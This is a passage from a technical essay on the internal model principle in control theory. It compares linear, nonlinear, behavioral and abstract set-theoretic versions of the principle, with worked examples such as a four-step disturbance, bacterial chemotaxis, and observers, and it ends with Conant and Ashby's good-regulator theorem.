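The proof is by counting dimensions. A constant and the first N harmonics have 2N + 1 coefficients in total. Any combination of them with small enough coefficients equals q(w(t)) for some small continuous q, so the controller must be able to generate all of these combinations. What it generates depends only on its starting state and the exosystem's. If together they have m dimensions, there would have to be a smooth map from an m-dimensional space onto a solid region of 2N + 1 dimensions, which is impossible when m is smaller than 2N + 1. For example, a controller with ten states, plus the exosystem's two, cannot cover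 the thirteen coefficients of a constant and six harmonics. Because N can be any number, the same argument rules out every finite-dimensional controller.

So for some problems with a fixed exosystem and a linear unperturbed plant, no smooth controller with finitely many states keeps the error at exactly zero under all small continuous changes of the plant. The theorem does not rule out discontinuous controllers, or controllers with infinitely many states, such as one that stores a whole period of its own command. It also does not cover changes of a restricted form. If the plant remains polynomial with a fixed degree, a linear model with finitely many harmonics can be enough. The theorem also does not rule out integral control for constant signals, because a constant that passes through a fixed nonlinear function is still a constant.

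*Robust internal models with a star-shaped attractor are linear* (Bin, Astolfi and Marconi, 2024) studies a class of nonlinear regulators that achieve robust regulation under unstructured uncertainty. It shows that if the attractor of such a regulator is star-shaped, meaning that some point in it can be joined to every other by a straight line inside it, the regulator must behave as a linear system on that attractor. Bin, Astolfi and Marconi take this as support for the conjecture that robust regulation is essentially a linear property.

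### What approximate regulation asks of a model

Bin, Astolfi and Marconi conclude from their 2020 result that engineers who want robustness in an uncertain nonlinear setting should aim for a small error rather than zero error. One way is to model only the first few harmonics. *Data-driven Internal Model Control for Output Regulation* (2025) replaces the exact problem with a "kth-order" one, and its controller contains copies of the "k-fold exosystem", which generates products of up to k of the exosystem's state variables. For the four-step exosystem and k = 2, the products of two state variables have the eigenvalues 1 and −1. Together with i and −i, these give the four modes that cancelled the bent disturbance.

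Hu, De Persis and colleagues (2024), in *Data-driven harmonic output regulation of a class of nonlinear systems*, test the idea on a simulated robot arm whose angle must follow cos t. Constant disturbances and disturbances at frequencies 1 and 2 act on the arm, and gravity makes it nonlinear. Every version of the controller has an integrator, plus between zero and four oscillators at frequencies 1, 2, 3 and 4.

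| Oscillators | Long-run error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.385 |
| 1 | 0.210 |
| 2 | 0.00088 |
| 3 | 0.00081 |
| 4 | 0.0000057 |

With two oscillators, the controller already contains all the exosystem's frequencies, but an error remains. Adding a third and fourth oscillator, at frequencies the exosystem lacks, makes the error about 150 times smaller. An oscillator driven at its own frequency would keep growing, as an integrator does when fed a constant error, so in a periodic steady state the error can have no component at that frequency. Hu and colleagues warn that this does not prove that adding oscillators can make the error arbitrarily small, because each one changes the loop and therefore the remaining error.

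The argument that a controller must contain a model no longer applies once a small error is acceptable. Isidori and Marconi show that for a class of nonlinear plants, the memoryless rule u = −k·e brings the error as close to zero as one likes if k is large enough. This controller has no state, so it cannot generate a correction while the error is zero. The survey by Bin and colleagues similarly notes that in classical linear control, feedback alone can shrink the error only with high gain, whereas an internal model removes it at moderate gain. A model is then a way to avoid high gain, which real plants often cannot tolerate. Good but imperfect regulation therefore does not show that a nonlinear system contains a model.

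### Systems without a separate controller

Biologists often study systems that nobody has divided into plant and controller, and robustness in Francis and Wonham's sense is also hard to test in these systems. Sontag points out that for the bacterium *E. coli*, such robustness would mean that adaptation survives arbitrary new connections between the chemicals outside the cell and the signals to its motors.

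Sontag's 2003 theorem therefore concerns a single undivided system with state x, external signal v and regulated output y:

ẋ = f(x) + v·g(x), y = h(x).

Here g is a function and not the plant gain. The system adapts to a class of signals if, for every signal in the class and every starting state, x stays bounded and y goes to zero. It contains an output-driven internal model if a change of coordinates splits x into two parts, z₁ and z₂, with

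ż₁ = f₁(z₁, z₂) + v·g₁(z₁, z₂)

ż₂ = f₂(y, z₂)

y = κ(z₁),

and if some readout ψ(z₂) can reproduce every signal in the class while y stays at zero. So z₂ receives only the output y, and it can generate the external signals without further input. The discrete-time analogue in the four-step example is ŵ, which receives only e. Its readout is g·ŵ₁, which equals v when the error is zero. No part of the controller computes this product with g, and Sontag's definition doesn't require one to, since it asks only that a suitable ψ exist.

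Sontag assumes signal detection instead of robustness. This means that, for some number r, the external signal v directly enters the rth time derivative of the output y, with a coefficient that is never zero, and doesn't enter any lower derivative. If r = 1, a jump in v makes the first derivative of y jump. The assumption excludes the system whose output is always zero. Sontag notes that it suits biology better than engineering, because a driver would prefer not to notice a change in the road's slope, whereas a cell often has to respond to a change before returning to normal.

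Signal detection also supplies the main step of the proof. In suitable coordinates, z₁ consists of y and its first r − 1 derivatives, and the rth derivative has the form b(z₁, z₂) + a(z₁, z₂)·v, where a is never zero. If y stays at zero, so do all its derivatives, and therefore

v = −b(0, z₂)/a(0, z₂).

The external signal is then a function of z₂ alone. To ensure that every signal in the class has a trajectory with y exactly zero, Sontag assumes that the exosystem keeps returning close to its starting state. This assumption covers constants and sinusoids but not ramps. Two further conditions guarantee the change of coordinates. They always hold for linear systems, but Sontag calls them quite strong for nonlinear ones. Without one of them, z₂ may also depend on derivatives of y.

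### Chemotaxis and the feedforward loop

*E. coli* swims toward nutrients, a behavior called chemotaxis. It responds when the concentration changes, but returns to random movement when the concentration stays constant at any level. Sontag takes a model in which x₁ and x₂ are the concentrations of free and bound receptors and v is the concentration of the chemical that binds to them:

ẋ₁ = a₁ − a₂x₁ + a₃x₂ − a₄x₁v

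ẋ₂ = a₅ − a₆x₂ + a₄x₁v

The output y is the deviation of receptor activity from its normal level, which in suitable units is a₁ + a₅ − a₂x₁ − (a₆ − a₃)x₂. Adding the two equations cancels the binding term, because binding only turns a free receptor into a bound one. What remains is

d(x₁ + x₂)/dt = y.

The total receptor concentration is therefore an integrator of the output. The signal-detection condition fails only if a₂ equals a₆ − a₃. Free and bound receptors then contribute equally to the activity, so y doesn't react to the chemical.

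The incoherent feedforward loop, a common circuit in cells, is a harder case. An external signal v promotes a product y directly, and also promotes a substance x that inhibits y. With all rate constants set to 1, the version in the survey by Bin and colleagues is

ẋ = v − x

ẏ = v/x − y.

For any constant v, x settles at v and y settles at 1. This looks like the feedforward compensator from the thermostat example. The variable x tracks the external signal and the circuit divides by it, and nothing leads from y back to x. But consider the quantity z = y − ln x. Its rate of change is

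ż = (v/x − y) − (v − x)/x = 1 − y.

So z integrates the deviation of y from 1, as Sontag's theorem predicts. When y = 1, z is constant and determines the signal through v = e^(1 − z). If v doubles, z must fall by ln 2, so the integral of y − 1 over time, which can be measured, is about 0.69 whatever the shape of the response.

### Is a model in new coordinates part of the system?

It would be arbitrary to count only the variables in which someone first wrote the equations. The total receptor concentration appears in neither of the original chemotaxis equations, but it is a perfectly good physical quantity. The antithetic controller, which biological engineers have built in *E. coli*, is similar. It uses two molecular species that annihilate each other. One forms at a fixed rate y₀ and the other at rate y:

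ẋ₁ = y₀ − k·x₁x₂

ẋ₂ = y − k·x₁x₂

The difference x₁ − x₂ integrates y₀ − y. No single molecule stores this integral, yet the circuit works as an integral controller.

Baltieri and colleagues contrast the kind of model in their theorem with a more explicit internal model, an actual mechanism in the system. Intervening on y distinguishes the two circuits in this way. If an experimenter adds y from outside and holds it above its normal level, x₁ − x₂ in the antithetic circuit keeps falling, as an integrator's state should. In the feedforward loop, x is unaffected because it depends only on v. With v = 1 and y held at 2, z settles at 2 instead of falling at rate 1. The equation ż = 1 − y depends on y following its own rule, which the intervention breaks. If the experimenter instead keeps y at 2 by steadily raising v, the equation holds and z does fall.

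The hidden integrator also depends on the exact form of the inhibition. If y forms at the rate v/x^0.9 instead of v/x, doubling v permanently raises y by about 7%. If x forms 10% faster, the circuit still adapts to v, but y settles at about 0.91 instead of 1. A stable controller with a real integrator would return y to its target in both cases.

The integrator in the feedforward loop therefore correctly describes how the loop responds to v, but it is not a component that y acts on. Sontag's definition does not distinguish such a description from such a component, because it covers only changes that enter through the external signal. The difference also matters for brains. Bin and colleagues list as an open question to what extent the nervous system represents internal models explicitly or only computes them implicitly.

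## Behavioral systems: laws that admit the disturbance when the error is zero

The integrator in the feedforward loop appeared only after a change of variables. Jan Willems's behavioral approach makes the choice of internal variables irrelevant, because it defines a system by the signals that its laws allow. In *The Behavioral Approach to Modeling and Control of Dynamical Systems*, Willems calls this set of signals the system's behavior and describes a model as "an exclusion law". Ohm's law, for example, excludes every voltage and current pair except those with V = R·I, and it doesn't specify which of the two is the cause.

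Willems uses a door closer to argue that controllers don't need fixed inputs and outputs either. The door is the plant, and the closer, a spring with a damper, is the controller. A feedback description would treat the closer as measuring the door's angle and returning a force that depends on the angle's second derivative, because the closer has mass. Engineers avoid such controllers because differentiating a measurement twice amplifies its noise. A real door closer doesn't have this problem because it measures nothing. It is bolted to the door, so the two share an angle and a force, and the laws of both hold at once. In this view, control means adding laws to those of the plant so that fewer signals remain possible.

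### The theorem

Fiaz, Takaba and Trentelman (2010), in *The Internal Model Principle: Asymptotic Tracking and Regulation in the Behavioral Framework*, prove a version of the principle in these terms. Let S be a linear system that relates the regulated error e to the external signal v. Its laws leave v free, meaning that every v can occur with some e. Without this condition, a controller could regulate by forbidding disturbances.

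The exosystem is now just a set E of signals. In the four-step example, E contains every v with v(t+2) = −v(t). We assume that E is non-decaying, meaning that zero is the only signal in E that dies out. Fiaz and colleagues show that this assumption does not reduce generality, for the same reason as in the linear theorem.

Now collect the external signals that S allows together with an error of exactly zero at all times:

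N_v(S) = { v : S allows the pair (0, v) }.

According to the theorem, e goes to zero for every v in E if and only if

- e goes to zero whenever v = 0 (stability), and
- E ⊆ N_v(S) (inclusion).

The inclusion is the internal model. It requires every signal that the exosystem can generate to be compatible with zero error.

For the proof, suppose both conditions hold, and take any allowed pair (e, v) with v in E. By the inclusion, S also allows (0, v). Since S is linear, it allows the difference (e, 0), so e goes to zero by stability.

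Conversely, suppose e goes to zero for every v in E. Stability follows because the zero signal belongs to E. For the inclusion, write the laws of S as

R₁e = −R₂v,

where R₁ and R₂ combine a signal with its derivatives, or in discrete time with its later values. Take any v in E and some e that occurs with it. Since e decays, so does the left-hand side. The right-hand side contains only non-decaying modes, so it is either zero or non-decaying. The two sides can be equal only if both are zero. But R₂v = 0 means that (0, v) satisfies the laws of S.

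Fiaz and colleagues work in continuous time, but the argument does not depend on it. *Design, parametrization, and pole placement of stabilizing output feedback compensators* (Blumthaler and Oberst, 2012) treats continuous and discrete behaviors together by letting the same symbol stand for either a derivative or a one-step shift.

### The four-step example and its rivals

The error equation of the four-step example already has the right form:

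e(t+2) + (1 − g)·e(t) = v(t+2) + v(t).

Setting e = 0 leaves v(t+2) + v(t) = 0, which is the exosystem's law, so N_v(S) equals E for every gain g. Stability holds for g between 0 and 2, as before.

The same test works for the other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Law relating e and v | v allowed when e = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Four-step controller | e(t+2) + (1 − g)·e(t) = v(t+2) + v(t) | v(t+2) = −v(t) |
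| Integrator | e(t+1) − (1 − g)·e(t) = v(t+1) − v(t) | constants |
| Feedforward, g = 1 | e(t) = 0 | every signal |
| Feedforward, g = 0.5 | e(t) = 0.5·v(t) | only v = 0 |
| No controller, command left free | none | every signal |

By this definition, the feedforward compensator contains a model of every exosystem at g = 1, even though it has no memory, and of none at g = 0.5. In the last row, nothing determines the command, so any v can occur with zero error, and the inclusion holds for every E. This system fails only the stability requirement, because e need not go to zero when v = 0. Removing laws can only enlarge N_v(S), so the inclusion alone is easiest to satisfy for a system that constrains nothing.

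One could exclude the compensator by requiring the inclusion to hold under small changes in the plant, as it does for the four-step controller. The theorem of Fiaz and colleagues doesn't require this. Blumthaler and Oberst leave robustness and the internal model principle in their setting to future work, which they note would have to begin by defining a distance between behaviors. Without one, "a small change in the plant" has no exact meaning when the plant is a set of signals.

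### Which system contains the model

S is the whole loop. After the theorem, Fiaz and colleagues remark that the plant must contain the exosystem's dynamics, but the plant there has no separate control variables. When they later prove which plants a controller can regulate, they apply the theorem to the plant and controller together, after eliminating the signals c that connect the two.

Undoing the elimination shows what the controller must allow. The loop allows (0, v) if the plant's laws allow some signal c together with e = 0 and v, and the controller's laws also allow c. The requirement on the controller therefore depends on which variables make up c. Under error feedback, c is the pair (e, u), so the controller must allow the required command u together with e = 0. This means it must be able to generate u with zero input, as in the linear and nonlinear versions. In the feedforward arrangement,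 c is the pair (v, u), and the compensator only has to allow pairs with u = v. Of these two arrangements, only error feedback requires a model in the controller, and only if the required command is not zero.

For a plant where it is zero, suppose the disturbance reaches the error by two routes of equal strength, one of which takes two steps longer:

e(t) = v(t) + v(t−2) − g·u(t).

Every four-step disturbance now cancels itself, so the controller u = 0 regulates perfectly. The inclusion holds, but the model is in the plant rather than in the controller. Fiaz and colleagues show that such disturbances, which are compatible with e and c both being zero, do not change which trajectories of e and c are possible, so the controller has to handle only the rest of the exosystem. If constant disturbances also occur, the two routes double them, and an integrator is enough to remove them. But the cancellation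 requires the two routes to be equally strong. If the delayed route has strength 0.9, a tenth of the four-step disturbance gets through, and the inclusion fails with u = 0.

A model can also be an ordinary mechanical part. Engineers quiet a machine that shakes at one frequency by attaching a small mass to it with a spring. Let x be the machine's position, which should stay at zero, q the position of the small mass, and v the shaking force:

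M·ẍ + D·ẋ + K·x = v + k·(q − x)

m·q̈ = −k·(q − x)

Setting x = 0 leaves v = −k·q and m·q̈ = −k·q, and therefore

v̈ = −(k/m)·v.

This law describes all sinusoids with frequency √(k/m). It does not contain the machine's mass, damping or stiffness, so the absorber works for any positive values of them, but the absorber's ratio k/m must be exactly right. Similarly, the four-step controller tolerates errors in g but not in the period. The absorber has no sensor and processes no signals, and it would be artificial to call the machine's position its input.

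### What "contains" now means

In the behavioral version, containing a model means that one set of signals includes another. Whether the inclusion holds depends only on the solutions of the equations, so we don't need to find the right coordinates or even mention a state. But the inclusion doesn't show which part of the loop is responsible for it. Baltieri and colleagues make a similar point about their own definition, in which a model is a map between systems and exists only in a designer's description of them.

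The inclusion also does not determine how many copies of the model the controller contains. In the example with two errors, the behavioral test gives the same result for one oscillator as for two if the gains are equal. The duplication that the linear theorem requires shows up only when the plant changes.

Engineers also use sets of signals as working models. The fundamental lemma of Willems and his coauthors shows that one sufficiently varied recording of a controllable linear system is enough to reconstruct all its trajectories of a given length, as linear combinations of recorded segments. *Data-Driven Output Regulation via Predictive Control* (Liu, Wang and Xie, 2026) extends this to plants with external signals from a known exosystem. The controller predicts by combining recorded segments, without identifying the plant's equations. It represents the exosystem by a list of basis signals,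 which in the four-step example would be 1, 0, −1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, −1.

The controller needs the disturbance's position in its cycle but not its amplitude, which is already in the recording. If the disturbance returns with a different amplitude, the predictions no longer apply directly. The recording therefore specifies more about the disturbance than J does. It also contains much more information about the plant than the four-step controller does, and Liu and colleagues use it to keep the commands within fixed limits while regulating.

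### What an observer must contain

*An internal model principle for observers* (Trumpf, Trentelman and Willems, 2011) proves a counterpart of the principle in which the thing modeled is the observed system.

Let P be the observed system, a set of pairs (y, z) in which y is measured and z is not. The observer is another system O, which shares y and adds an estimate ẑ of z. Trumpf and colleagues call the observer exact if the estimation error ẑ − z is always zero, and asymptotic if the error always goes to zero. It is a tracking observer if an error that has been zero throughout the past stays zero.

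They also require the observer to be nonintrusive, meaning that attaching it must not change the observed system's behavior. Trumpf and colleagues hint at the reason in their slides, with an "observer" that allows only the zero signal. Attaching this observer forces y to zero. If y determines z, then z and its estimate are also zero, so the error is always zero even though the observer contains no model of the system.

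For a nonintrusive observer, each of the following is necessary and sufficient.

| Type | O must contain | When y = 0, O must ensure that |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | all of P | ẑ is zero |
| Asymptotic | the controllable part of P and the non-decaying part of the remainder | ẑ goes to zero |
| Tracking | the controllable part of P | ẑ stays zero if it was zero throughout the past |

The controllable part is the largest subsystem in which any past can be joined to any future after some delay. The rest evolves on its own, like an exosystem. In general, the observer must contain any part of the observed system's behavior that should not appear in the error.

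If the observer is exact, O contains every pair (y, z) in P. Since the observer is nonintrusive, O contains (y, ẑ) for some ẑ, and since it is exact, ẑ = z.

"Contain" again means that one set includes another, so O may be much larger than P. Suppose we measure the first coordinate of the four-step exosystem and want to estimate the second. Because w₂(t+1) = w₁(t), the rule ẑ(t+1) = y(t) gives the right answer from the second value onward. This observer contains every pair of signals that the exosystem can produce, as the theorem requires, but its only law is a one-step delay, which carries no information about the period. A full copy of J would also work, with a correction to synchronize it. In *A behavioral approach to estimation in the presence of disturbances*, Pereira, Rocha and Ntogramatzidis describe an observer that imposes the observed system's laws on the estimate, and call it "trivial".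 An exact observer's laws must hold for the observed system and determine the estimate, but they need not include all of that system's laws.

In state-space form, the observer can be smaller than the plant too. Take a plant with state x, command u, measurement y = Cx and unmeasured quantity z = Vx, and an observer with state s:

ẋ = Ax + Bu

ṡ = Ks + Ly + Mu, ẑ = Qs

Suppose that every plant mode the command cannot influence is non-decaying, and that the observer has no superfluous states. Trumpf and colleagues show that the observer is then asymptotic if and only if all the modes of K decay and some matrix U satisfies

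UA − KU = LC, M = UB, V = QU.

The difference d = s − Ux then obeys ḋ = Kd, so s converges to Ux. The observer follows a linear function of the plant's state x, and Ux can have fewer dimensions than x.

Observers and regulators need to contain different things. A regulator's loop must admit the exosystem's signals, and the model may sit anywhere in the loop. Under the observer theorem, the observer itself must contain the model, which includes the plant's response to commands. Suppose the task is to estimate the correction z = g·u from the command u alone. Every signal of this system belongs to its controllable part, so even a tracking observer must contain the whole system, and the rule ẑ = ĝ·u does so only if ĝ = g. The four-step regulator does not need the exact value of g. In their slides, Trumpf and colleagues point to a duality between nonintrusive observers and open-loop reference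 tracking. The example fits this duality, since the feedforward compensator also needs the exact value of g.

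## Sets and functions: a faithful copy inside the controller

The behavioral definition compares sets of signals and leaves out the controller's internal states. Wonham's abstract version brings those states back, but uses only sets and functions, without matrices or derivatives. Wonham proved a first form of it for abstract automata in *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle* (1976) and restated it in 2018. In this version, a controller contains a model if, once regulation has succeeded, it runs an isomorphic copy of the exosystem, meaning that each exosystem state has its own controller state and the two update rules match under this correspondence.

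### The four assumptions

Let X be the set of joint states, each specifying the states of the exosystem, the plant and the controller. The function α: X → X updates the joint state by one step, and γ: X → X_C picks out the controller's part. The exosystem has a set of states X_E and, since nothing feeds into it, its own update rule α_E. Let K be the set of joint states in which the error is zero.

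Wonham makes four assumptions:

- Internal stability: in the long run, the exosystem's state determines everything else. In symbols, there is a one-to-one map i: X_E → X with α(i(w)) = i(α_E(w)), and every trajectory enters the set A = i(X_E) after finitely many steps.
- Perfect regulation: the error is zero on this attractor, so A ⊆ K.
- Feedback structure: while the error is zero, the controller's next state depends only on its current one. For any x and x′ in K, if γ(x) = γ(x′), then γ(α(x)) = γ(α(x′)).
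- Detectability: someone who watched only the controller could eventually work out where on the attractor the system had started. For any x and x′ in A, if γ(αᵗ(x)) = γ(αᵗ(x′)) for every t ≥ 0, then x = x′.

Wonham takes X to be finite and leaves out the technical details of the infinite case. He compares the exosystem to an orchestra, and the controller and plant to "an attentive but passive audience". The map i links each exosystem state to exactly one joint state. Baltieri and colleagues later drop this link.

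*Distilling the internal model principle* gives an example of a system that is detectable but has no feedback structure. The state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary, and an observer sees only the first digit after the point. At each step, that digit drops out and the others shift one place to the left. The system is detectable because the whole sequence of observations gives every digit of the original number. It has no feedback structure because two numbers with the same first digit can differ in the second.

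### The theorem and its proof

From these assumptions Wonham derives three statements:

1. There is exactly one function α_C: X_C → X_C with α_C(γ(x)) = γ(α(x)) for all x in K.
2. The same equation holds for all x in A.
3. γ is one-to-one on A.

His 2018 note omits the proof, which is short. For the first statement, take a controller state c, choose any x in K whose controller part is c, and let α_C(c) be γ(α(x)). By the feedback assumption, any other choice of x gives the same result. (α_C is defined only on controller states that occur in K.) The second statement follows because A lies inside K.

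For the third, suppose x and x′ in A have the same controller part. By the feedback assumption, their successors also have the same controller part. The successors are again in A, and therefore in K, so the assumption applies again at each step. The controller therefore passes through the same states forever, whether the system starts from x or x′. By detectability, x = x′.

Applying i and then γ therefore gives a one-to-one homomorphism from exosystem states to controller states. The controller states that occur on A, with the rule α_C, are an isomorphic copy of the exosystem.

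Without detectability the first two statements still hold, but the copy can be very poor. *Distilling the internal model principle* gives the example of a robot that moves one unit to the right along the integers at each step, and a controller whose state is "even" or "odd". The controller alternates correctly between its two states, so it satisfies the equation for α_C, but its states don't record that the robot keeps moving to the right.

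### Checking the four-step example

At g = 1, a joint state of the four-step example is a pair (w, ŵ), and γ picks out ŵ. The plant is a bare gain and has no state of its own. Since the error is w₁ − ŵ₁, the controller's rule simplifies to

ŵ(t+1) = (−ŵ₂(t), w₁(t)).

To get a finite set, let w be one of the four points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and let each coordinate of ŵ be −1, 0 or 1. The rule maps each of these 36 joint states to one of the 36.

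If the mismatch w − ŵ is (a, b), the error is a. In one step, J turns the mismatch into (−b, a) and the controller's correction removes the a, leaving (−b, 0). After the next step the mismatch is (0, 0). So every trajectory reaches ŵ = w within two steps and stays there.

This gives internal stability, with i(w) = (w, w). The error is zero whenever ŵ = w, so regulation is perfect. When the error is zero, ŵ moves to Jŵ regardless of w, so the feedback structure condition holds. Detectability holds because the controller's state on the attractor is w itself. The theorem then gives α_C = J.

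The attractor A is smaller than the zero-error set K. Of the 36 joint states, 12 have zero error, but only four of these have ŵ = w. In the other eight, the mismatch is (0, b) with b not zero, so the error is −b at the next step. K is therefore not forward-closed, which Wonham notes is usual. The proof of the third statement has to start in A because the feedback assumption does not cover a trajectory after it leaves K.

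Detectability and feedback structure are compatible, although Thobani (2024) notes in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that they can seem to conflict. Detectability makes the controller's states depend on where the exosystem started, while the feedback structure cuts the controller off from the exosystem once the error is zero. The controller gets its information before then, from nonzero errors.

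At g = 0.5 the example no longer fits the finite version, because the controller approaches ŵ = 2w but never reaches it. On the limiting set, the rule is still J and γ is still one-to-one.

The feedforward compensator fails only one of the assumptions, detectability. Because it has no memory, its single state never changes and so gives no information about where the exosystem started. The compensator reads the disturbance at every step, but it still meets the formal feedback condition, because that condition concerns only the controller's state, which never changes, and not its command. At g = 1, internal stability and perfect regulation hold too.

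### From robustness to feedback

The theorem above is Wonham's first assertion, which assumes the feedback structure. His second assertion derives it from robustness.

The controller's update is c′ = upd(w, p, c), where w, p and c are the states of the exosystem, plant and controller. On the attractor, w determines the other two, so we can write them as p(w) and c(w). Wonham lets parameters vary and assumes that internal stability, perfect regulation and detectability hold for all their values. Changing the parameters replaces the three states with R(w), S(p(w)) and T(c(w)), where R, S and T each have their own parameter. R must be compatible with the exosystem's rule, so it can only move w to another trajectory of the same exosystem. In the four-step example, R could change the amplitude and phase but not the period.

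The controller must still stay in step with the exosystem, so

upd(R(w), S(p(w)), T(c(w))) = T(c(α_E(w))).

The right-hand side contains neither R nor S. Wonham then assumes rich parameter perturbation, which he calls "crucial". As the parameters vary with w fixed, R(w) must run through the exosystem's states and S(p(w)) through the plant's states. The controller's next state is the same for all of these states, so it depends only on the controller's current state. This is the feedback structure on the attractor, and the rest follows as before.

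The assumption of rich parameter perturbation is much stronger than robustness in the linear theorem. Taken literally, the four-step controller does not satisfy it. From ŵ = (1, 0), the controller moves to (0, 1) if w = (1, 0), but to (0, −1) if w = (−1, 0). If a controller satisfied the assumption, its next move in such states would not depend on the exosystem or the plant, so it could not correct a mismatch there.

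The linear theorem requires p copies because the controller's steady state changes with the plant. Wonham's equation holds the controller's state fixed while R and S vary, and his conclusion does not require a particular number of copies. In the example with two regulated errors and both gains equal to 1, a single oscillator counts as a faithful copy. The second assertion is therefore a weaker guide to real regulators than the first, whose assumptions the four-step controller meets exactly.

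### Noise

Even the first assertion requires the controller to run on its own while regulation succeeds, so Baltieri and colleagues' objection about noisy systems applies to it. *Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* similarly points out that in many control systems the error becomes small but never reaches zero, so the controller keeps correcting.

Suppose the disturbance in the four-step example contains noise n(t) of at most 0.1 in either direction, so that v(t) = w₁(t) + n(t). The error equation at g = 1 then gives

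e(t+2) = n(t+2) + n(t),

which can be as large as 0.2. A designer would reasonably count any error up to 0.2 as success, and let K contain all states within this tolerance. But now take ŵ = (1, 0). If the disturbance is 1, the error is zero and ŵ moves to (0, 1). If the disturbance is 0.8, the error is −0.2 and ŵ moves to (0, 0.8). Both cases are within the tolerance and start from the same controller state, but they lead to different ones, so the feedback assumption fails.

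*Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* considers treating small errors as zero, but doubts that this works for every system, because the ignored errors might grow in a chaotic one. In the four-step example, the designer can easily make the controller ignore every error up to 0.2, as a thermostat might ignore half a degree. Within this tolerance, ŵ follows J alone and the feedback structure holds. But small mismatches between w and ŵ persist, so several exosystem states can accompany the same sequence of controller states, and detectability fails. Internal stability also fails, because the exosystem's state no longer determines the controller's state.

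The theorem thus covers neither the controller that reacts to small errors nor the one that ignores them, although both were built around J and would still follow it if the error were exactly zero. If we already know a controller's rule, a defender of the theorem can fairly reply that the theorem describes the loop without noise, and that noise doesn't remove the copy from the design. But this doesn't help someone who only observes a noisy regulator doing well and wants to infer that it contains a copy.

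Treating the noise as part of the exosystem makes the problem worse, because the controller would then need a copy of the noise source. *Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* notes that a deterministic controller that runs on its own cannot be isomorphic to a truly random exosystem, since each of the controller's states has only one successor.

### Does the theorem assume its conclusion?

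Another objection is that the theorem proves very little even when all its assumptions hold. *Distilling the internal model principle* shows that, in the simple case where every joint state is on the attractor, feedback structure and detectability together are equivalent to γ being one-to-one. The proof above gives one direction. For the other, if γ is one-to-one, two joint states with the same controller part are the same state, so they have the same successor, and a single observation of the controller identifies the starting point.

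The copy follows directly from γ being one-to-one. Each controller state then belongs to only one joint state, and the next controller state is the controller part of the next joint state. Any one-to-one relabeling of any system carries a copy of the system's rule in this way, so the theorem's assumptions seem to include its conclusion.

Regulation plays only a small part in the proof. The proof uses only two properties of K, that it contains A and that the feedback assumption holds on it. If K were the set of states where the error is exactly 5, the same argument would show that a controller that always brings the system there contains a faithful copy.

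One can also ensure detectability by redefining the exosystem, merging any states that always lead to the same controller states. Wonham remarks that he could drop the detectability assumption by replacing the exosystem with its "observable factor". The feedforward compensator has only one state, so merging states this way reduces the exosystem to a single state, and the compensator trivially contains a faithful copy of it.

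The defenders reply that real regulators meet the assumptions, and that an engineer can often check them without first looking for a model. Under error feedback, for example, the controller's wiring guarantees the feedback structure. *Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* accepts the proof as correct and grants that the linear version seems to describe useful regulators.

For the four-step plant, detectability follows from regulation. On the attractor, the command must cancel the disturbance, and the controller's state determines the command. Exosystem states that produce different disturbances therefore require different commands, and so different sequences of controller states. Two successive disturbances, w₁ and −w₂, are enough to identify w. So under error feedback, detectability doesn't have to be assumed separately for a plant that needs a different correction for every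 exosystem state.

This reasoning corresponds to the step in the linear proof where a nonzero disturbance forces the controller's state to be nonzero. The abstract theorem replaces that step with an assumption, so it leaves out the reason a regulator needs a model. If the plant needs no correction, as with the motor that was its own integrator, the controller needs no memory and detectability fails.

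The feedback assumption also adds a condition of its own, because it covers all of K and not only the attractor. Suppose the feedforward compensator is given a memory m that stores the latest measured exosystem state, so that m(t+1) = w(t), while the command is still u = v. After one step, m stays one step behind w and follows the rule J. On the attractor it is a faithful copy, although it only records a measurement. But at g = 1 the error is zero in every joint state, so K also contains states with the same m and different w. These have different successors, so the feedback assumption fails and the memory doesn't count as a model. It would count if K were defined as the attractor alone. Thobani considers making the causal requirement explicit by stipulating that the exosystem have no causal effect on the controller while regulation is perfect.

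The objection is therefore correct about the proof. Applying the theorem to a particular regulator requires a separate argument that the regulator meets the assumptions, and that argument contains most of the information about plants and feedback.

### What the copy leaves out

The rule α_C describes the controller only while the error is zero. In the finite four-step example, 24 of the 36 joint states have a nonzero error, and from each of them the controller moves to a state other than Jŵ. The correction that makes ŵ match w again is not part of the model. *Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* objects that an agent steering the world from bad states to good ones also needs to model the bad states.

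The same essay compares the copy to two correct clocks in different towns. They are isomorphic, but if someone moves the hands of one clock, the other doesn't follow. The essay counts the pair as satisfying the theorem's conditions. Under Wonham's 2018 assumptions, this is true only if X leaves out the states in which the clocks disagree, because clocks that start an hour apart stay an hour apart and never reach the attractor. In the four-step controller, by contrast, if someone shifts w, an error appears and ŵ catches up within two steps. This difference lies in how the two parts of the system are connected, and the copy would be the same rule in either case.

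The copy also leaves out the effects of actions the controller doesn't take. The joint rule α already includes how the controller chooses commands, so it has no separate variable for an action. On the attractor at g = 1, each w occurs with exactly one command, u = w₁, and J contains nothing about the plant, so it doesn't show what another command would have done. To choose between commands by comparing their results, a controller would need information about how the error depends on u, which an exact copy of the exosystem does not contain. Wonham writes that the principle, as he states it, "crudely represents only a primitive 'intelligence'", and he leaves adaptation, learning and problem-solving as open questions.

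## Homomorphic images: a simplified copy, and of what

A regulator often doesn't need an exact copy of the exosystem. If two weather patterns require the same heating, a thermostat can treat them as the same. Some theorists therefore count a controller as a model even if it merges states of the world, as a 12-hour dial merges 3:00 with 15:00. The idea goes back to Conant and Ashby's slogan about good regulators, although their theorem uses an even weaker notion of a model.

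### Conant and Ashby's theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, describe regulation with three variables. S is what happens in the system, R is the regulator's response, and Z = ψ(R, S) is the outcome, where ψ is a fixed function. S is random, and a regulator is a rule p(R | S) that gives the probability of each response to each event in the system. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome,

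H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

as small as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are. It is zero if only one outcome ever occurs.

The four-step disturbance v is 1 a quarter of the time, −1 a quarter of the time, and 0 otherwise. Let S be v, R the command u, and Z the error v − u. The entropy of the error is 1.5 bits when u = 0 and zero when u = v.

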